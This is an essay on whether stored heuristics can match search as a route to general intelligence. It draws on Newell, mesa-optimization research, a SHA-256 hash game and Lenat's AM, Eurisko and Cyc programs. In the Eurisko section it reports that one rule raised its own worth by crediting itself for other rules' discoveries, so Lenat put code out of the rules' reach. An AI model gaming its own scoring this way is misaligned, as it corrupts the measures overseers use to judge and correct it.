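# How far heuristics can go toward general intelligence without much search

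## Heuristics, search and what the question asks

A heuristic is a quick rule or learned pattern that usually gives a good answer without comparing many alternatives. Search takes more work, because the solver generates several candidate solutions or sequences of actions, evaluates them and picks one. People and most capable computer programs use both. Researchers disagree about how wide a range of problems a system could solve if it had an enormous stock of overlapping rules and recognised patterns but compared almost no alternatives when a problem arrived.

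Someone with four errands to run can drive her usual loop, which takes no thought, or compare routes on a map. Four stops allow 24 different orders, and if she estimates the driving time for each and takes the shortest, she has searched. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) gives almost the same case as its example of planning by machine, a mobile robot that considers possible routes on a map and chooses the best by a measure such as travel time. The work grows quickly with the number of stops, since ten stops allow 3,628,800 orders.

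Look-ahead means working out the consequences of possible future moves before choosing the present one. The shopper looks ahead when she reasons that frozen peas from the first stop will have thawed by the fourth. Search and look-ahead usually go together, but either can occur without the other. Someone choosing among three coats compares candidates without tracing any chain of events, and someone who runs through a single plan in her head to check that it works looks ahead without comparing anything.

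The weekly loop works until the council closes a road. After that, the habit produces no route or a bad one, while the map method works as well as before. *Fundamental Mechanisms of Human Learning* (2025) describes the same contrast in people. Deliberation is flexible but uses a lot of computation and energy, whereas habits use little of either but are slow to acquire through practice and harder to adapt.

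That difference matters because the question is about general intelligence, which here means the ability to solve a wide range of problems, including unfamiliar ones, without retraining for each. A problem is unfamiliar if the solver cannot take its solution directly from cases it has met or trained on. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* starts from a similar idea, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "efficient cross-domain optimisation", and describes two ways it might work. A single compact method might handle most real-world problems, or general ability might come from combining many narrow problem-solvers. A mind made of heuristics would roughly fit the second description, but the essay also allows the ensemble to build new narrow solvers on the spot, which might take search.

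### Preparation and deliberation

In practice, search needs heuristics. If the shopper adopts the rule "frozen food last", the supermarket must be the final stop, and only 6 of the 24 orders remain to compare. Chess players narrow their options on a much larger scale. Gobet and Charness (2006) note in *Expertise in Chess* that master players can use recognition to cut the options at each point to three or four plausible moves. Even so, an average master game lasts 76 individual moves, and four options at each move give 4<sup>76</sup> possible lines, a 46-digit number. So players and programs also need rules for deciding when to stop following a line and judge the position they have reached.

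Heuristics often come out of search. The shopper may have compared routes carefully when she moved to the town, kept the best one and not thought about it since. If so, her habit stores the result of that search. Earlier search need not involve the solver at all. Evolution tries out many organisms, a tradition can accumulate the successes of many generations, and the training of a neural network tests and adjusts its internal settings over a huge number of steps. A claim that a system solves problems "without search" therefore has to specify when, because a system that does no search at the moment of decision may still depend entirely on a great deal of earlier search.

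Allen Newell, a founder of both artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, treated this mixture as a trade-off between preparation and deliberation in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). Preparation is the knowledge a system has ready before the problem arrives. Deliberation is the work it does afterwards, measured roughly by the number of situations it considers. A system can reach the same level of performance with more of one and less of the other, so on a chart of stored knowledge against search, systems of equal strength lie on a downward-sloping curve.

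In chess, the standard example, programs rely on search and people rely on knowledge, and both can play extremely well. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched hundreds of millions of positions per second. Gobet and Charness report an estimate that moderately skilled human players generate about four moves a minute when they analyse.

This is good evidence that the trade-off exists over a wide range, but it doesn't show what happens at the end of the curve, because Kasparov still calculated. It is still unknown whether the curve for a given level of performance ever reaches zero search, and whether it does so with a set of rules that anyone could build or learn.

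Newell's model of the mind, a computer architecture called Soar, includes a mechanism for moving along the curve. According to *Soar (A. Newell et al.)*, every cognitive act in the model is some form of search. When Soar resolves an impasse, a process Newell called chunking stores the solution in long-term memory, so the system can use it the next time a similar situation arises. Practice thus turns deliberation into preparation, but in this model the system has to deliberate first.

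### Direct and amortised optimisation

In machine learning, the same divide is described as direct versus amortised optimisation. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, defines direct optimisation as working out the best response to each particular situation as it arises. The usual example is Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly explores promising sequences of moves and averages the results. Amortised optimisation means learning a function from many examples of problems and good solutions, then applying it to each new problem. The term comes from the idea of spreading a cost over many uses. Collecting the examples and fitting the function takes a lot of work, but applying the function takes little, so with enough uses the initial work per answer becomes negligible.

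The post also gives a reason to expect a limit on what amortised optimisation can achieve. More computing power brings a direct optimiser closer to the best solution, but it brings an amortised one closer to the best summary of its data, which is a different target if the data contain no good solution to the problem. How well an amortised optimiser performs beyond its examples depends on how well the learned function generalises, and according to the post, current neural networks probably don't generalise arbitrarily far. However, direct optimisation works badly when the number of possible actions is very large, when chance plays a big part or when the solver can see only some of the situation. Those conditions are common in ordinary life, which is one reason not to assume that search is what makes intelligence general.

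Most strong planning systems combine heuristics with search. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, used a tree search guided by learned functions that suggested moves and estimated the value of positions. People seem to combine the two more flexibly. Conjecture summarises the psychological literature as showing that we rely almost entirely on amortised responses when a task is familiar or our attention is overloaded, and can plan when a task is new and we have the energy for it.

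Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked which of these a training process will produce. They define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A system doesn't qualify just by producing good results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very effectively, but its designer did the optimising. On their account, most plants only carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance, while human brains also run searches of their own.

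Optimisation can happen during training, to shape a finely tuned set of heuristics, or in the trained system, as it works on each problem. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, argues that heuristics look like the better choice for many machine learning systems, because developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it. Hubinger and colleagues thought Go, chess and shogi were already exceptions, but later chess networks cast some doubt on that view.

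### When a heuristic pays for itself

The economics of amortisation come down to a short calculation. Let *T* be the one-off cost of learning a heuristic, *s* the cost of searching each time and *h* the cost of applying the heuristic each time. After *n* uses the searcher has paid *ns* and the heuristic user has paid *T* + *nh*. The two are equal when

*n* = *T* / (*s* − *h*),

and beyond that number of uses the heuristic is cheaper. If the shopper spends an hour working out a good loop, and would otherwise spend ten minutes comparing routes every Saturday against one minute recalling the habit, she breaks even after 60/9 uses and is ahead from the seventh trip.

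The rule assumes that both methods give equally good answers, and often they don't. If the habitual loop takes five minutes longer to drive than the best route of the day, her saving per trip falls from nine minutes to four, and she needs fifteen trips to break even. If it takes nine minutes longer, she never breaks even. The rule also assumes that the problem doesn't change. If the roads change every month, she has to spend *T* again each time. *The Compilation of Decision Models* (2013), a formal analysis of when a computer should rely on precomputed responses, accounts for memory use as well as delay, and shows that the best configuration depends on how much each action is worth and how the evidence in the domain is distributed.

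For a problem that comes up exactly once, *n* is 1, and a special-purpose heuristic is worth learning only if learning it takes less effort than a single search. A more general heuristic can still help with unfamiliar problems, because its value depends on how many problems it covers, and those problems need not be identical. For example, a shopper can use the rule "frozen food last" in towns they have never visited.

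Hubinger and colleagues built a toy model that comes at this from the side of variety. Suppose an environment contains *N* kinds of problem, each needing a completely different policy, and the training process has a total budget *P* of optimisation power. One can measure that power in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies under consideration. Training can put the whole budget into tuning, which gives each kind of problem *P*/*N*. Alternatively it can spend an amount *f*(*x*) on building a system able to do *x* bits of optimisation for itself on whatever problem it faces. Each kind of problem then receives

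(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *P* is 1,000 and that a search ability worth 10 bits takes 200 of that to build. With 10 kinds of problem, pure tuning gives each kind 100 bits and the searching system gives each 90, so heuristics do better. With 100 kinds, pure tuning gives 10 bits and the searching system gives 18. Search does better once there are more than *f*(*x*)/*x* kinds of problem, which is 20 here.

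The authors call this a toy model with questionable simplifications. The most important one is the assumption that every kind of problem needs a completely distinct policy, which someone who thinks heuristics can go a long way would reject. If rules overlap, so that each one helps with hundreds of kinds of problem and new problems are mostly new combinations of old parts, the tuning budget isn't divided *N* ways and the case for search weakens. The model doesn't show how much real problems overlap, so we have to find that out by looking at them.

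Two further pressures in the same analysis have opposite effects. A search procedure can store competent behaviour very compactly. For example, a program that solves any maze may be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Training that favours simple systems should therefore favour search. But search takes time to run, so training that penalises slow answers should favour heuristics worked out in advance.

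### Three versions of the question

With unlimited memory, heuristics could match search on any finite task, because a table could list the best response to every possible situation. Nobody could build such a table for chess, let alone for running a company. Whether heuristics can match search is therefore a meaningful question only if they are limited to a set of rules that a realistic process could learn and a realistic system could store. Even with that limit, people mean at least three different things by the question.

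On **familiar tasks**, the solver has already met many problems of the same kind, and the question is whether its stored knowledge can do as well as search on the next one. Sometimes it can. For example, Hubinger and colleagues point out that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. It is unclear how complicated a familiar task can get before there are too many rules to learn.

A system has no stored answer for an unfamiliar task, so it has to extend or combine its heuristics. Doing this well is closest to what people want from general intelligence. A system might be superb at everything it trained on and still be poor at unfamiliar tasks, so good results on familiar tasks are only weak evidence of this ability.

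Some people hold the most ambitious version of the claim, that heuristics suffice for **every realistic task**, meaning any task that matters in practice. One realistic task that no feasible set of heuristics could handle would refute it, but a contrived task would not, so much of the argument depends on what counts as realistic.

### Signs that a system is searching

To use a real case as evidence, we need to know whether the system was searching when it solved the problem. Three signs suggest that it was: it does better with more time, it internally represents alternatives it did not choose, and it still performs well on unfamiliar problems. All three are fallible. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) illustrates why with an agent that turns left at a junction. The agent may have considered both paths, repeated a stored response to a familiar sight, or followed a local rule, and someone who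 sees only the turn cannot tell which.

More time should help a solver that searches, because it can examine more candidates, but not one that only looks up answers. Some methods, however, need time without comparing anything. A child who multiplies 347 by 86 the way she learned in school weighs no alternatives, yet she will fail if she is stopped after ten seconds. Timing data from real settings are even harder to interpret. Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* reports on a study of professional chess tournaments in which faster moves were, on average, better. But players may think longest about the hardest positions, in which case the pattern is little evidence of whether thinking helps. A useful test would give comparable solvers the same problems under different time limits.

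Evidence from inside the system looks more direct. In the best-known example, which Sion recounts, the neuroscientists Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, while rats approached a choice point in a maze. The activity that normally signals a rat's current location instead represented places ahead of it, sometimes along one path and then along the other. This fits the account of deliberation in *A mechanistic model of trust based on neural information processing* (2024), in which the brain follows one imagined sequence to its end and evaluates it before starting the next.

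Still, finding an alternative inside a system is weaker evidence than it seems. The system may be using a stored prediction about the other path rather than simulating it, or it may represent the other path without using it. The measuring tool can also produce a false finding. Researchers typically train a small separate program, called a probe, to read information from a network's internal activity. Sion tried this on language models choosing between paths in a symbolic environment, but a probe that could identify the chosen path could also identify the unchosen one by elimination. With a redesigned test that removed this shortcut, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Sion doesn't conclude that the models represented no alternatives, since a different probe or different conditions might have revealed them. Better evidence would come from altering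 the represented alternative and seeing whether the choice changes, an experiment that Sion proposes but did not run.

Success on unfamiliar problems counts as a sign of search because a searcher can work from the problem itself, while a heuristic depends on some resemblance to past problems. But a heuristic can work well beyond the problems it came from. The rule for carrying a digit, for example, gives the right sum for numbers that nobody has added before. Researchers also rarely know everything that a person has experienced or that a large network saw in training, so they are often making an educated guess when they call a problem unfamiliar. Failure doesn't rule out search either, because a planner with a wrong map can compare many routes and still choose a bad one.

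## A game that heuristics cannot learn

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a post by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, treats Go, chess and shogi as games that need search. One commenter disagreed, expecting a large enough bundle of learned heuristics to play chess well. A co-author replied that it was a matter of degree, since heuristics do pretty well, adding search does better, and more search does better still. The commenter answered bluntly that "'just heuristics' is enough for arbitrary levels of performance".

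The commenter accepted that search might improve any particular heuristic player, but denied that heuristics have a ceiling. On this view, if a network runs something like a tree search internally, a larger network with the same training probably wouldn't, because it would have room for enough heuristics to do without one.

A reply offered a counterexample, a game in which two players alternate for ten turns, starting with an empty string. On each turn, the player adds A or B to the end, and then the hash function SHA-256 scrambles the whole string into a new one. Player 1 wins if the first binary digit of the string is 1 after the tenth turn. Otherwise, Player 2 wins.

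### What the scrambling does

A hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length, and always gives the same output for the same input. SHA-256 produces 256 binary digits. Its designers wanted the output to look unrelated to the input, and in practice it does. For example, the hash of the letter A begins 559aead0 in hexadecimal, and the hash of B begins df7e70e5. A leading 5 means the first binary digit is 0, and a leading d means it is 1, so if the game lasted one turn, Player 1 would win with B and lose with A. The only known way to find this out is to calculate the hash. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, but cryptographers have been attacking the function since 2001 without finding one that would help here.

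Heuristics work in chess because positions that look alike usually have similar prospects, and an extra queen usually helps. In the hash game, two strings that differ by one digit lead to unrelated results, and no string at turn five looks more promising than another.

### Playing it alone

The same comment suggests a one-player version that starts from a random string, which is easier to analyse. Treat each possible final string as a coin toss. A player who chooses letters by any rule that avoids computing hashes wins half the time. If she waits until one move remains and computes both hashes, she loses only when both begin with 0, which happens a quarter of the time. With *d* moves left she can reach *m* = 2<sup>*d*</sup> final strings, and she loses only if every one of them is a losing string. Her chance of winning is therefore

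1 − (1/2)<sup>*m*</sup>.

| Moves she looks ahead from the end | Final strings within reach | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 93.75% |
| 3 | 8 | 99.6% |

Looking three moves ahead takes at most 14 hashes (two, then four, then eight), which a laptop computes in far less than a thousandth of a second. A player can make the first seven moves without looking ahead. The game therefore needs very little search, but a player who does none will win only 50% of the time, however long she practises.

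### Two perfect players

For two players, the calculation runs backwards from the end. Let *x* be the chance that a position is a win for Player 1. Player 2 moves last, so before the tenth turn Player 1 is winning only if both continuations are good for Player 1, which has probability *x*<sup>2</sup>. On the ninth turn Player 1 has the choice and needs only one of two such positions. Two turns of perfect play therefore change *x* into

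1 − (1 − *x*<sup>2</sup>)<sup>2</sup>.

Starting from 0.5 and applying this five times gives 43.8%, 34.6%, 22.5%, 9.9% and finally 1.9%. Player 1 wins about one game in fifty, because the small advantage of moving last compounds at every stage.

That figure is an average over many imaginary scrambling functions. The real game uses one particular function and always starts from the empty string, so with perfect play the same player wins every time, and someone could memorise how. There are only 1,023 positions in which anyone has to move. If the game favours Player 2, that player needs to remember replies for just 62 of them, one for each sequence of moves Player 1 might make. Somebody would have to search the game once to write the list, but after that anyone could play perfectly from memory. As first stated, then, the two-player game doesn't refute the claim about heuristics.

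The counterexample depends on the random start, which prevents a player from memorising the answers. The number of possible 256-bit strings has 78 decimal digits, so nobody could store a table of them. The defender of heuristics conceded the general point about the game, but later wondered whether a neural network might get some accuracy on the one-player version without memorising it. If SHA-256 works as intended, the network could do that only by learning to compute the hash and comparing the results for A and B, which would be a search.

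### Which real tasks resemble the game

The defender's main response was to restrict the claim to "realistic" tasks, while admitting to having no definition of the word yet. Without a definition, the defender could end up calling a task realistic only if heuristics can handle it. A fairer test is to identify what makes the hash game hopeless for heuristics and look for the same features in other tasks. In the hash game, similar positions have unrelated values, and the player can't tell from a half-finished game how it is going. The game also suits search unusually well, since the player can work out the exact result of any move with almost no computation.

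Bitcoin mining is a commercial activity with all of these features. Miners earn money by hashing slightly different versions of a block of data until a hash falls below a target number. Companies fill warehouses with chips that do nothing else, and experience doesn't help miners guess which version will work. If mining counts as a realistic task, it refutes even the restricted claim. But Bitcoin's designers chose the hash function because it defeats shortcuts, so a defender of the claim could fairly call the task contrived.

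Code-breaking is a more mixed case. Suppose a thief steals a list of hashed passwords and has to guess the originals. If a password consists of 20 random letters, there are about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> possibilities and no reason to try one before another. Heuristics can't help the thief here, and he will never finish a search. But people mostly choose names, dates and common words, so a thief who tries those first will recover many passwords quickly. He is still searching, but his knowledge of human habits makes the search much shorter.

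Scheduling looks much less like the hash game, because swapping two jobs usually changes a schedule's quality only slightly. Some versions need no search. To minimise the average time until a job is finished on a single machine, the best order is always shortest first, however many jobs there are. Jobs of one, two and six hours then finish after one, three and nine hours, an average of just over four hours, while the reverse order gives an average of nearly eight.

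No known quick rule always finds the schedule that finishes a set of jobs earliest on two identical machines. A common heuristic assigns the longest remaining job to whichever machine is free first. With jobs of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 hours, this takes seven hours, although putting the two long jobs on one machine and the three short ones on the other takes six. Mathematicians have proved that the heuristic never takes more than a sixth longer than the best schedule on two machines, so this example is its worst case. The original claim was about arbitrary levels of performance, so that sixth matters when judging whether heuristics suffice for this task.

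Proving theorems is somewhat like playing the hash game, because a promising argument can fail at the last step and the number of possible next steps is enormous. But in mathematics, unlike in the hash game, similar statements often have similar proofs, and proving a special case usually teaches a mathematician something about the general one.

Another objection in the thread was that search generalises well only if the system can accurately determine its options, their consequences and how good those consequences are. The game is easy for search because it meets these conditions, but many practical tasks don't. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, is given the rules of each game, so it can simulate any line of play exactly. The commenter contrasted it with the systems that OpenAI and DeepMind built for the video games Dota and StarCraft, which did not use AlphaZero's approach.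 Their skill seemed to come mostly from training, although the commenter acknowledged that the networks might have been searching in some way that nobody could see.

### Machine learning and a child's puzzles

Another comment proposed machine learning as a realistic task that seems hard to do without search. The defender answered that people learn fairly well without searching, depending on how loosely one uses the word "search", and so do systems that have been trained to learn. Even the standard training method didn't look like search to the defender, because it calculates which small change to a network's settings would reduce its error and makes that change without comparing alternatives. The defender accepted that learning by trial and error with rare rewards looks like search, but doubted that such learning gets very far on its own. The defender saw learning from frequent rewards or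 demonstrations as more like following instructions.

The person who had raised machine learning was thinking partly of their daughter's logic puzzles. When she starts a new game, she tries many random moves on the board and backtracks when they fail. The parent often does the same thing mentally. As her intuition builds, she recognises solutions earlier, sometimes as soon as she sees a new level. Eventually the puzzles become harder, or change in a way that her intuition doesn't cover, and she goes back to trial and error.

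This is one parent's recollection, and it shows only that the girl searched, not that she needed to. Still, it fits Newell's account of practice. It also bears on unfamiliar problems, because although she kept learning heuristics, she returned to search each time they weren't enough for the puzzles. The defender replied that someone who knows the rules of a game can simulate moves, which does seem like search, but that people usually don't have a good model of their situation and need something else. How people cope with new problems outside puzzles is therefore a separate question, which a later section covers.

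### The limit on fixed depth

A second argument in principle comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. It applies to transformers, the neural networks behind most language models. A transformer produces each word or fragment of a word by passing its input once through a fixed stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer does a huge number of calculations in parallel, but a pass has the same number of sequential steps whether the question is easy or hard.

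*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) explains why that could be a problem. It models reasoning as a chain of states in which the solver chooses each operation after seeing the result of the previous one, and stops when a test shows it has reached the goal. In a single pass, a transformer can follow a fixed recipe such as "do the second operation, then the first, then the third", but it struggles when each result determines the next step and the number of steps has no fixed limit.

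Tracking shuffled cups is a simple example. Five labelled cups stand in a row, and a player hears a long list of swaps and has to give the final order. A person updates the order after every swap, so 1,000 swaps take 1,000 steps. A parallel machine can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in about ten rounds. But a longer list needs more rounds, and nobody knows a practical method that keeps the number of rounds fixed for lists of any length.

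The theorems that Nwadike and colleagues cite, by William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and others, place transformers in a class of fixed-depth circuits called TC<sup>0</sup>. They apply to networks whose depth stays the same as inputs get longer, whose size grows only moderately, and whose internal numbers have limited precision. The conclusion that such a network can't track the cups also depends on the unproved conjecture, which most complexity theorists believe, that TC<sup>0</sup> is too weak for tasks of this kind. Even if the conjecture is true, the result is about lists of unlimited length, and a large enough network could handle every list of up to 1,000 swaps.

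The argument is also less about search than it first appears, because Nwadike and colleagues call any process search if both its next step and its stopping point depend on intermediate results. Someone tracking cups doesn't compare alternatives, and neither does a child doing long multiplication. A system made entirely of heuristics could track the cups if allowed to apply its rules repeatedly, and a language model can do roughly that by writing out its intermediate steps.

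A network of fixed depth can do a small search by examining several candidates in parallel. In the hash game, it could in principle evaluate all eight final strings at once. But SHA-256 has at least 64 rounds, and each uses the result of the one before, so looking three moves ahead takes at least 192 rounds in sequence. A network as deep as GPT-3 would have to fit at least two rounds into every layer, unless training found a shortcut that cryptographers haven't found.

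### Hard in the worst case

These theorems concern the worst case. They show that a method fails on some inputs, but not how often those inputs come up in practice. The same is true of the better-known results about NP-hard problems. If a widely believed conjecture is right, no method for these problems is both fast and correct on every instance.

The classic example is satisfiability, which asks whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that meet every condition on a list. Fifty variables allow about a quadrillion combinations, and in the worst case every known method has to check a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the number of variables. But a commenter on the post by Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that many hard problems become easy when they have the right structure. If every condition involves only two variables, a fast method exists. The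 same is true of Horn problems, in which each condition either makes one variable true when certain others are all true, or forbids certain variables from all being true together. The solver starts with every variable false, makes a variable true only when a condition forces it to, and checks the prohibitions at the end. With 50 variables, this takes at most 50 changes and no guessing.

The commenter used these examples to dispute a different claim, the assumption in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model that the ability to search takes about the same effort to build in any environment. The commenter argued that a practical optimiser has to include knowledge of its domain or it will repeat work that training has already done. One of the authors agreed that the effort varies and said the model needs it only to be "relatively independent" of the environment.

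Without such knowledge, the only advantage of search is that it can keep trying candidates until one works. Suppose one of 1,024 strings wins and nothing distinguishes it from the others. A searcher will need 512.5 tries on average, whatever order she checks them in. The no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this result by showing that no search method beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem. So a defender of heuristics can fairly reply that no general-purpose search is efficient on every problem either. Both approaches depend on regularities in the problems people actually face.

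Random satisfiability problems give some idea of how unevenly difficulty is spread. When each condition involves three variables, the hardest problems cluster around a ratio of about 4.3 conditions to each variable. With far fewer conditions, solutions are plentiful and simple methods find them, while with far more, contradictions tend to show up sooner. Real scheduling and design problems aren't random, and often have structure that makes them easier still. Cryptographers, however, need a function that is hard to predict for practically every input, which a worst-case theorem can't guarantee. Their confidence in SHA-256 comes mainly from years of failed attempts to break it.

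## Programs built from hand-written heuristics: AM, Eurisko and Cyc

Heuristics fail at the hash game because nothing a player learns from one position carries over to the next. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought most of the world was more regular than that. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, he called heuristics "compiled hindsight", which should work wherever the future resembles the past. From the mid-1970s until his death in 2023, he worked on three programs, AM, Eurisko and Cyc, which are still the most direct attempts to get broad ability from many explicit rules.

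### How AM chose what to do

Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), describes a program that created mathematical concepts and looked for patterns in them. AM started with 115 elementary concepts, mostly from set theory, such as union and equality, but number was not among them. Each concept had about two dozen slots for things like examples, definitions and generalisations, and most of the slots were blank. AM filled them using around 250 heuristics, which were if-then rules that could fill a slot, create a new concept or propose a task for later.

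Proposed tasks went onto a ranked list, the agenda. Every task came with one or more reasons, and the rule that proposed it gave each reason a rating *R* between 0 and 1,000. AM then calculated a priority for the task:

priority = √(sum of *R*<sup>2</sup>)/1,000 × (0.2*A* + 0.3*F* + 0.5*C*),

where the square-root term can't exceed 1. *A* and *F* are fixed scores for the kind of action and the kind of slot, and *C* is the current worth of the concept. Take the task of checking the examples of prime numbers, with reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The first part comes to 0.648. If *A* is 100, *F* is 700 and *C* is 800, the second part is 630, and the priority is 408. Lenat had no justification for this particular formula and found that its exact form hardly mattered.

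AM repeatedly carried out the task at the top of its agenda and added any new tasks that resulted. At a typical moment it had a few thousand possible tasks, of which Lenat thought perhaps six were sensible. AM was therefore searching, and Lenat described it as a search program in the subtitle of his thesis.

He also measured how much the ranking helped. When AM chose at random from the top 20 tasks, it needed about three times as much computing time for each major discovery. When it chose at random from every task that any rule had ever proposed, and all concepts started with equal worth, it was at least a hundred times slower. He could not test the search without the heuristics, because AM's rules proposed every task and it would have done nothing without them. A chess program, by contrast, can still try every legal move without heuristics.

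### From sets to prime numbers

AM's route to the primes began with equality. One way it looked for examples of equality was to test random pairs of lists, which are almost never equal (two out of 244 in Lenat's illustration). One of AM's heuristics was to propose a more general version of any test that almost always fails, so it generalised equality to "has the same length as", which led to the natural numbers by the 44th task. AM reached multiplication at the 57th, and another general rule, to consider the inverse of any interesting operation, led to the divisors of a number.

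At task 65, AM worked out the divisors of 26 numbers in about nine seconds. Task 66 came from a rule to look at extreme cases, which here meant numbers with very few divisors. AM found no numbers without divisors, and only the number 1 had a single divisor. It found 24 with exactly two, such as 13, and 11 with exactly three, such as 49. It created one new concept for numbers with two divisors and another for numbers with three.

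AM then looked up which other concepts 49 was an example of and found odd numbers and perfect squares. It checked the other ten numbers with three divisors, and all were perfect squares, but not all were odd. This led to task 67, in which AM took their square roots and found that every root had exactly two divisors. Squaring a number with two divisors also always gave one with three. AM estimated the chance of coincidence at under one in a thousand and raised the score of the two-divisor numbers from 100 to 600. The user then told AM to call them primes.

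Within another 13 tasks AM had conjectured that every number above 1 is the product of exactly one collection of primes, a theorem central to number theory. By task 106 it had reached Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and printed a warning that this would be "cute but useless". AM had no methods of proof and only checked patterns against examples.

### Why AM worked and why it ran dry

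AM defined about 200 new concepts. By Lenat's count, about 130 were reasonable to explore, including some two dozen that were significant, and the other 60 or 70 were "real losers", such as the set of even primes. He also counted two moments of real insight and about twenty times as many stupid detours. One of AM's good ideas was to study numbers with unusually many divisors. Lenat had thought this a waste of time until he found regularities in them. It later turned out that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had published on the same numbers in 1915.

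It is hard to know how much of this success Lenat had built into AM. He proposed to collect heuristics by analysing past discoveries and writing a new rule wherever one was missing, and he acknowledged that an author who knows a result may unconsciously encode the steps that lead to it. The best evidence against this worry is a test in which he added basic ideas from plane geometry, such as point, line and angle, but no new heuristics. AM then derived congruent and similar triangles. But when he deleted only the concept of equality, AM never got to numbers.

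In *AM*, a critique with the same short title as Lenat's thesis, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that his techniques remained obscure despite the program's impressive performance. The thesis partly supports this complaint. Lenat wrote that the heuristics were often interwoven in large blocks of code, so he couldn't easily record what each one contributed. Readers therefore can't be sure that the tidy if-then rules, as printed in the appendix, produced AM's results. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, called AM a success in its behaviour but a "methodological failure", because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to learn why it succeeded and failed.

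*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) attributes much of AM's power to its notation. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, and its basic operations were small edits to those programs. In Lisp, two lists are equal if their first items match and the remaining lists are equal. Deleting the comparison of first items leaves a program that tests only whether both lists run out together, which is the idea of equal length. Similarly, multiplication with the same number in both places is squaring. Lisp is so close to elementary mathematics that small edits to a useful concept often produce another useful concept.

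AM stopped making progress partly because its heuristics became less useful as it moved further from its starting concepts. Rules for sets were of limited use for number theory, and AM could create a concept like "prime" without creating good rules for working on primes. A mathematician who spends a year on primes learns new rules of thumb. Haase (1987) reported in *Discovery Systems* that the expected generation of automated super-mathematicians never appeared.

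### Eurisko and rules that change rules

Lenat's remedy was to treat heuristics as another subject for the program to explore. His paper *EURISKO* describes AM's successor, which took this approach and was applied to several fields besides mathematics. Eurisko stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, with slots for its conditions, actions and past record, so one heuristic could work on another. For example, if a rule had usually failed but occasionally succeeded, a second rule could produce a narrower version for the cases where it had worked.

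Producing new heuristics by editing old ones was much harder than Lenat had expected. Lenat and Brown found that the small edits that had worked well for AM in mathematics usually turned a good heuristic into a useless one. For example, if "few" is changed to "many" in the rule "if X has very few examples, generalise X", the program starts making its vaguest concepts vaguer. Lenat made some progress by splitting heuristics into many small slots, so that an edit to a slot was more likely to be meaningful. But he had in effect to design a notation in which good rules were only a few small edits apart. For AM, Lisp had already provided one.

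Eurisko's best-known result came from a tournament of the war game Traveller, in which each player designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, by the journalist George Johnson for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, explains that a program testing every possible fleet would spend most of its time on nonsensical designs. Eurisko used heuristics to choose designs, tested them in simulated battles, and adjusted both the designs and the heuristics. Lenat easily won the 1981 tournament with the resulting fleet, although he told Johnson that he had never played the game by hand. He won again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules.

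The winning fleet was unlike what a human player would have entered. The list collins355 posted in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981* has 96 ships, 75 of them slow, armoured missile ships of one design. At the listed price of about 13 billion credits each, those 75 would use up nearly the whole budget.

It is less clear how much of this was Eurisko's doing. Lenat ran the program overnight and went through its output himself, discarding bad ideas and encouraging good ones. A commenter on *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* cites Lenat's own estimate that he deserved 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, but suspects that even 40% is generous because Lenat had a program to promote. Since a single expert selected the results each morning, nobody can now separate the two contributions. Either way, the fleet came from search done in simulated battles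 before the tournament, and Lenat then needed only a simple way of playing the ships.

Eurisko also had trouble judging its own rules. It gave each heuristic a worth that rose when the heuristic contributed to something valuable. Lenat reported that one new rule quickly reached almost the highest possible worth, and he found that it only added its own name to the list of contributors whenever another rule made a valuable discovery. Because rules could edit almost any part of the program, they could also have edited a safeguard against this, so he eventually put some of the code where no rule could change it. A system that learns its heuristics from data can have this problem as easily as one whose author writes them.

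### Cyc and the breadth hypothesis

Lenat concluded that his programs stopped making discoveries because they had too little knowledge. A person who gets stuck on a problem can draw on a lifetime of knowledge about other things, but AM's knowledge was limited to sets. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down the common-sense knowledge that people rarely state. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples, such as that people have to be awake to eat, and that you can usually see someone's nose but not their heart.

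Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) set out the theory behind the project in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. Their knowledge principle is that a program must know a great deal about the world it operates in to perform a complex task well. Their breadth hypothesis is that, to behave intelligently in unexpected situations, a program must also be able to fall back on increasingly general knowledge and draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. For example, a doctor who meets an unknown infection can use what she knows about infections in general, or compare its spread to that of a rumour.

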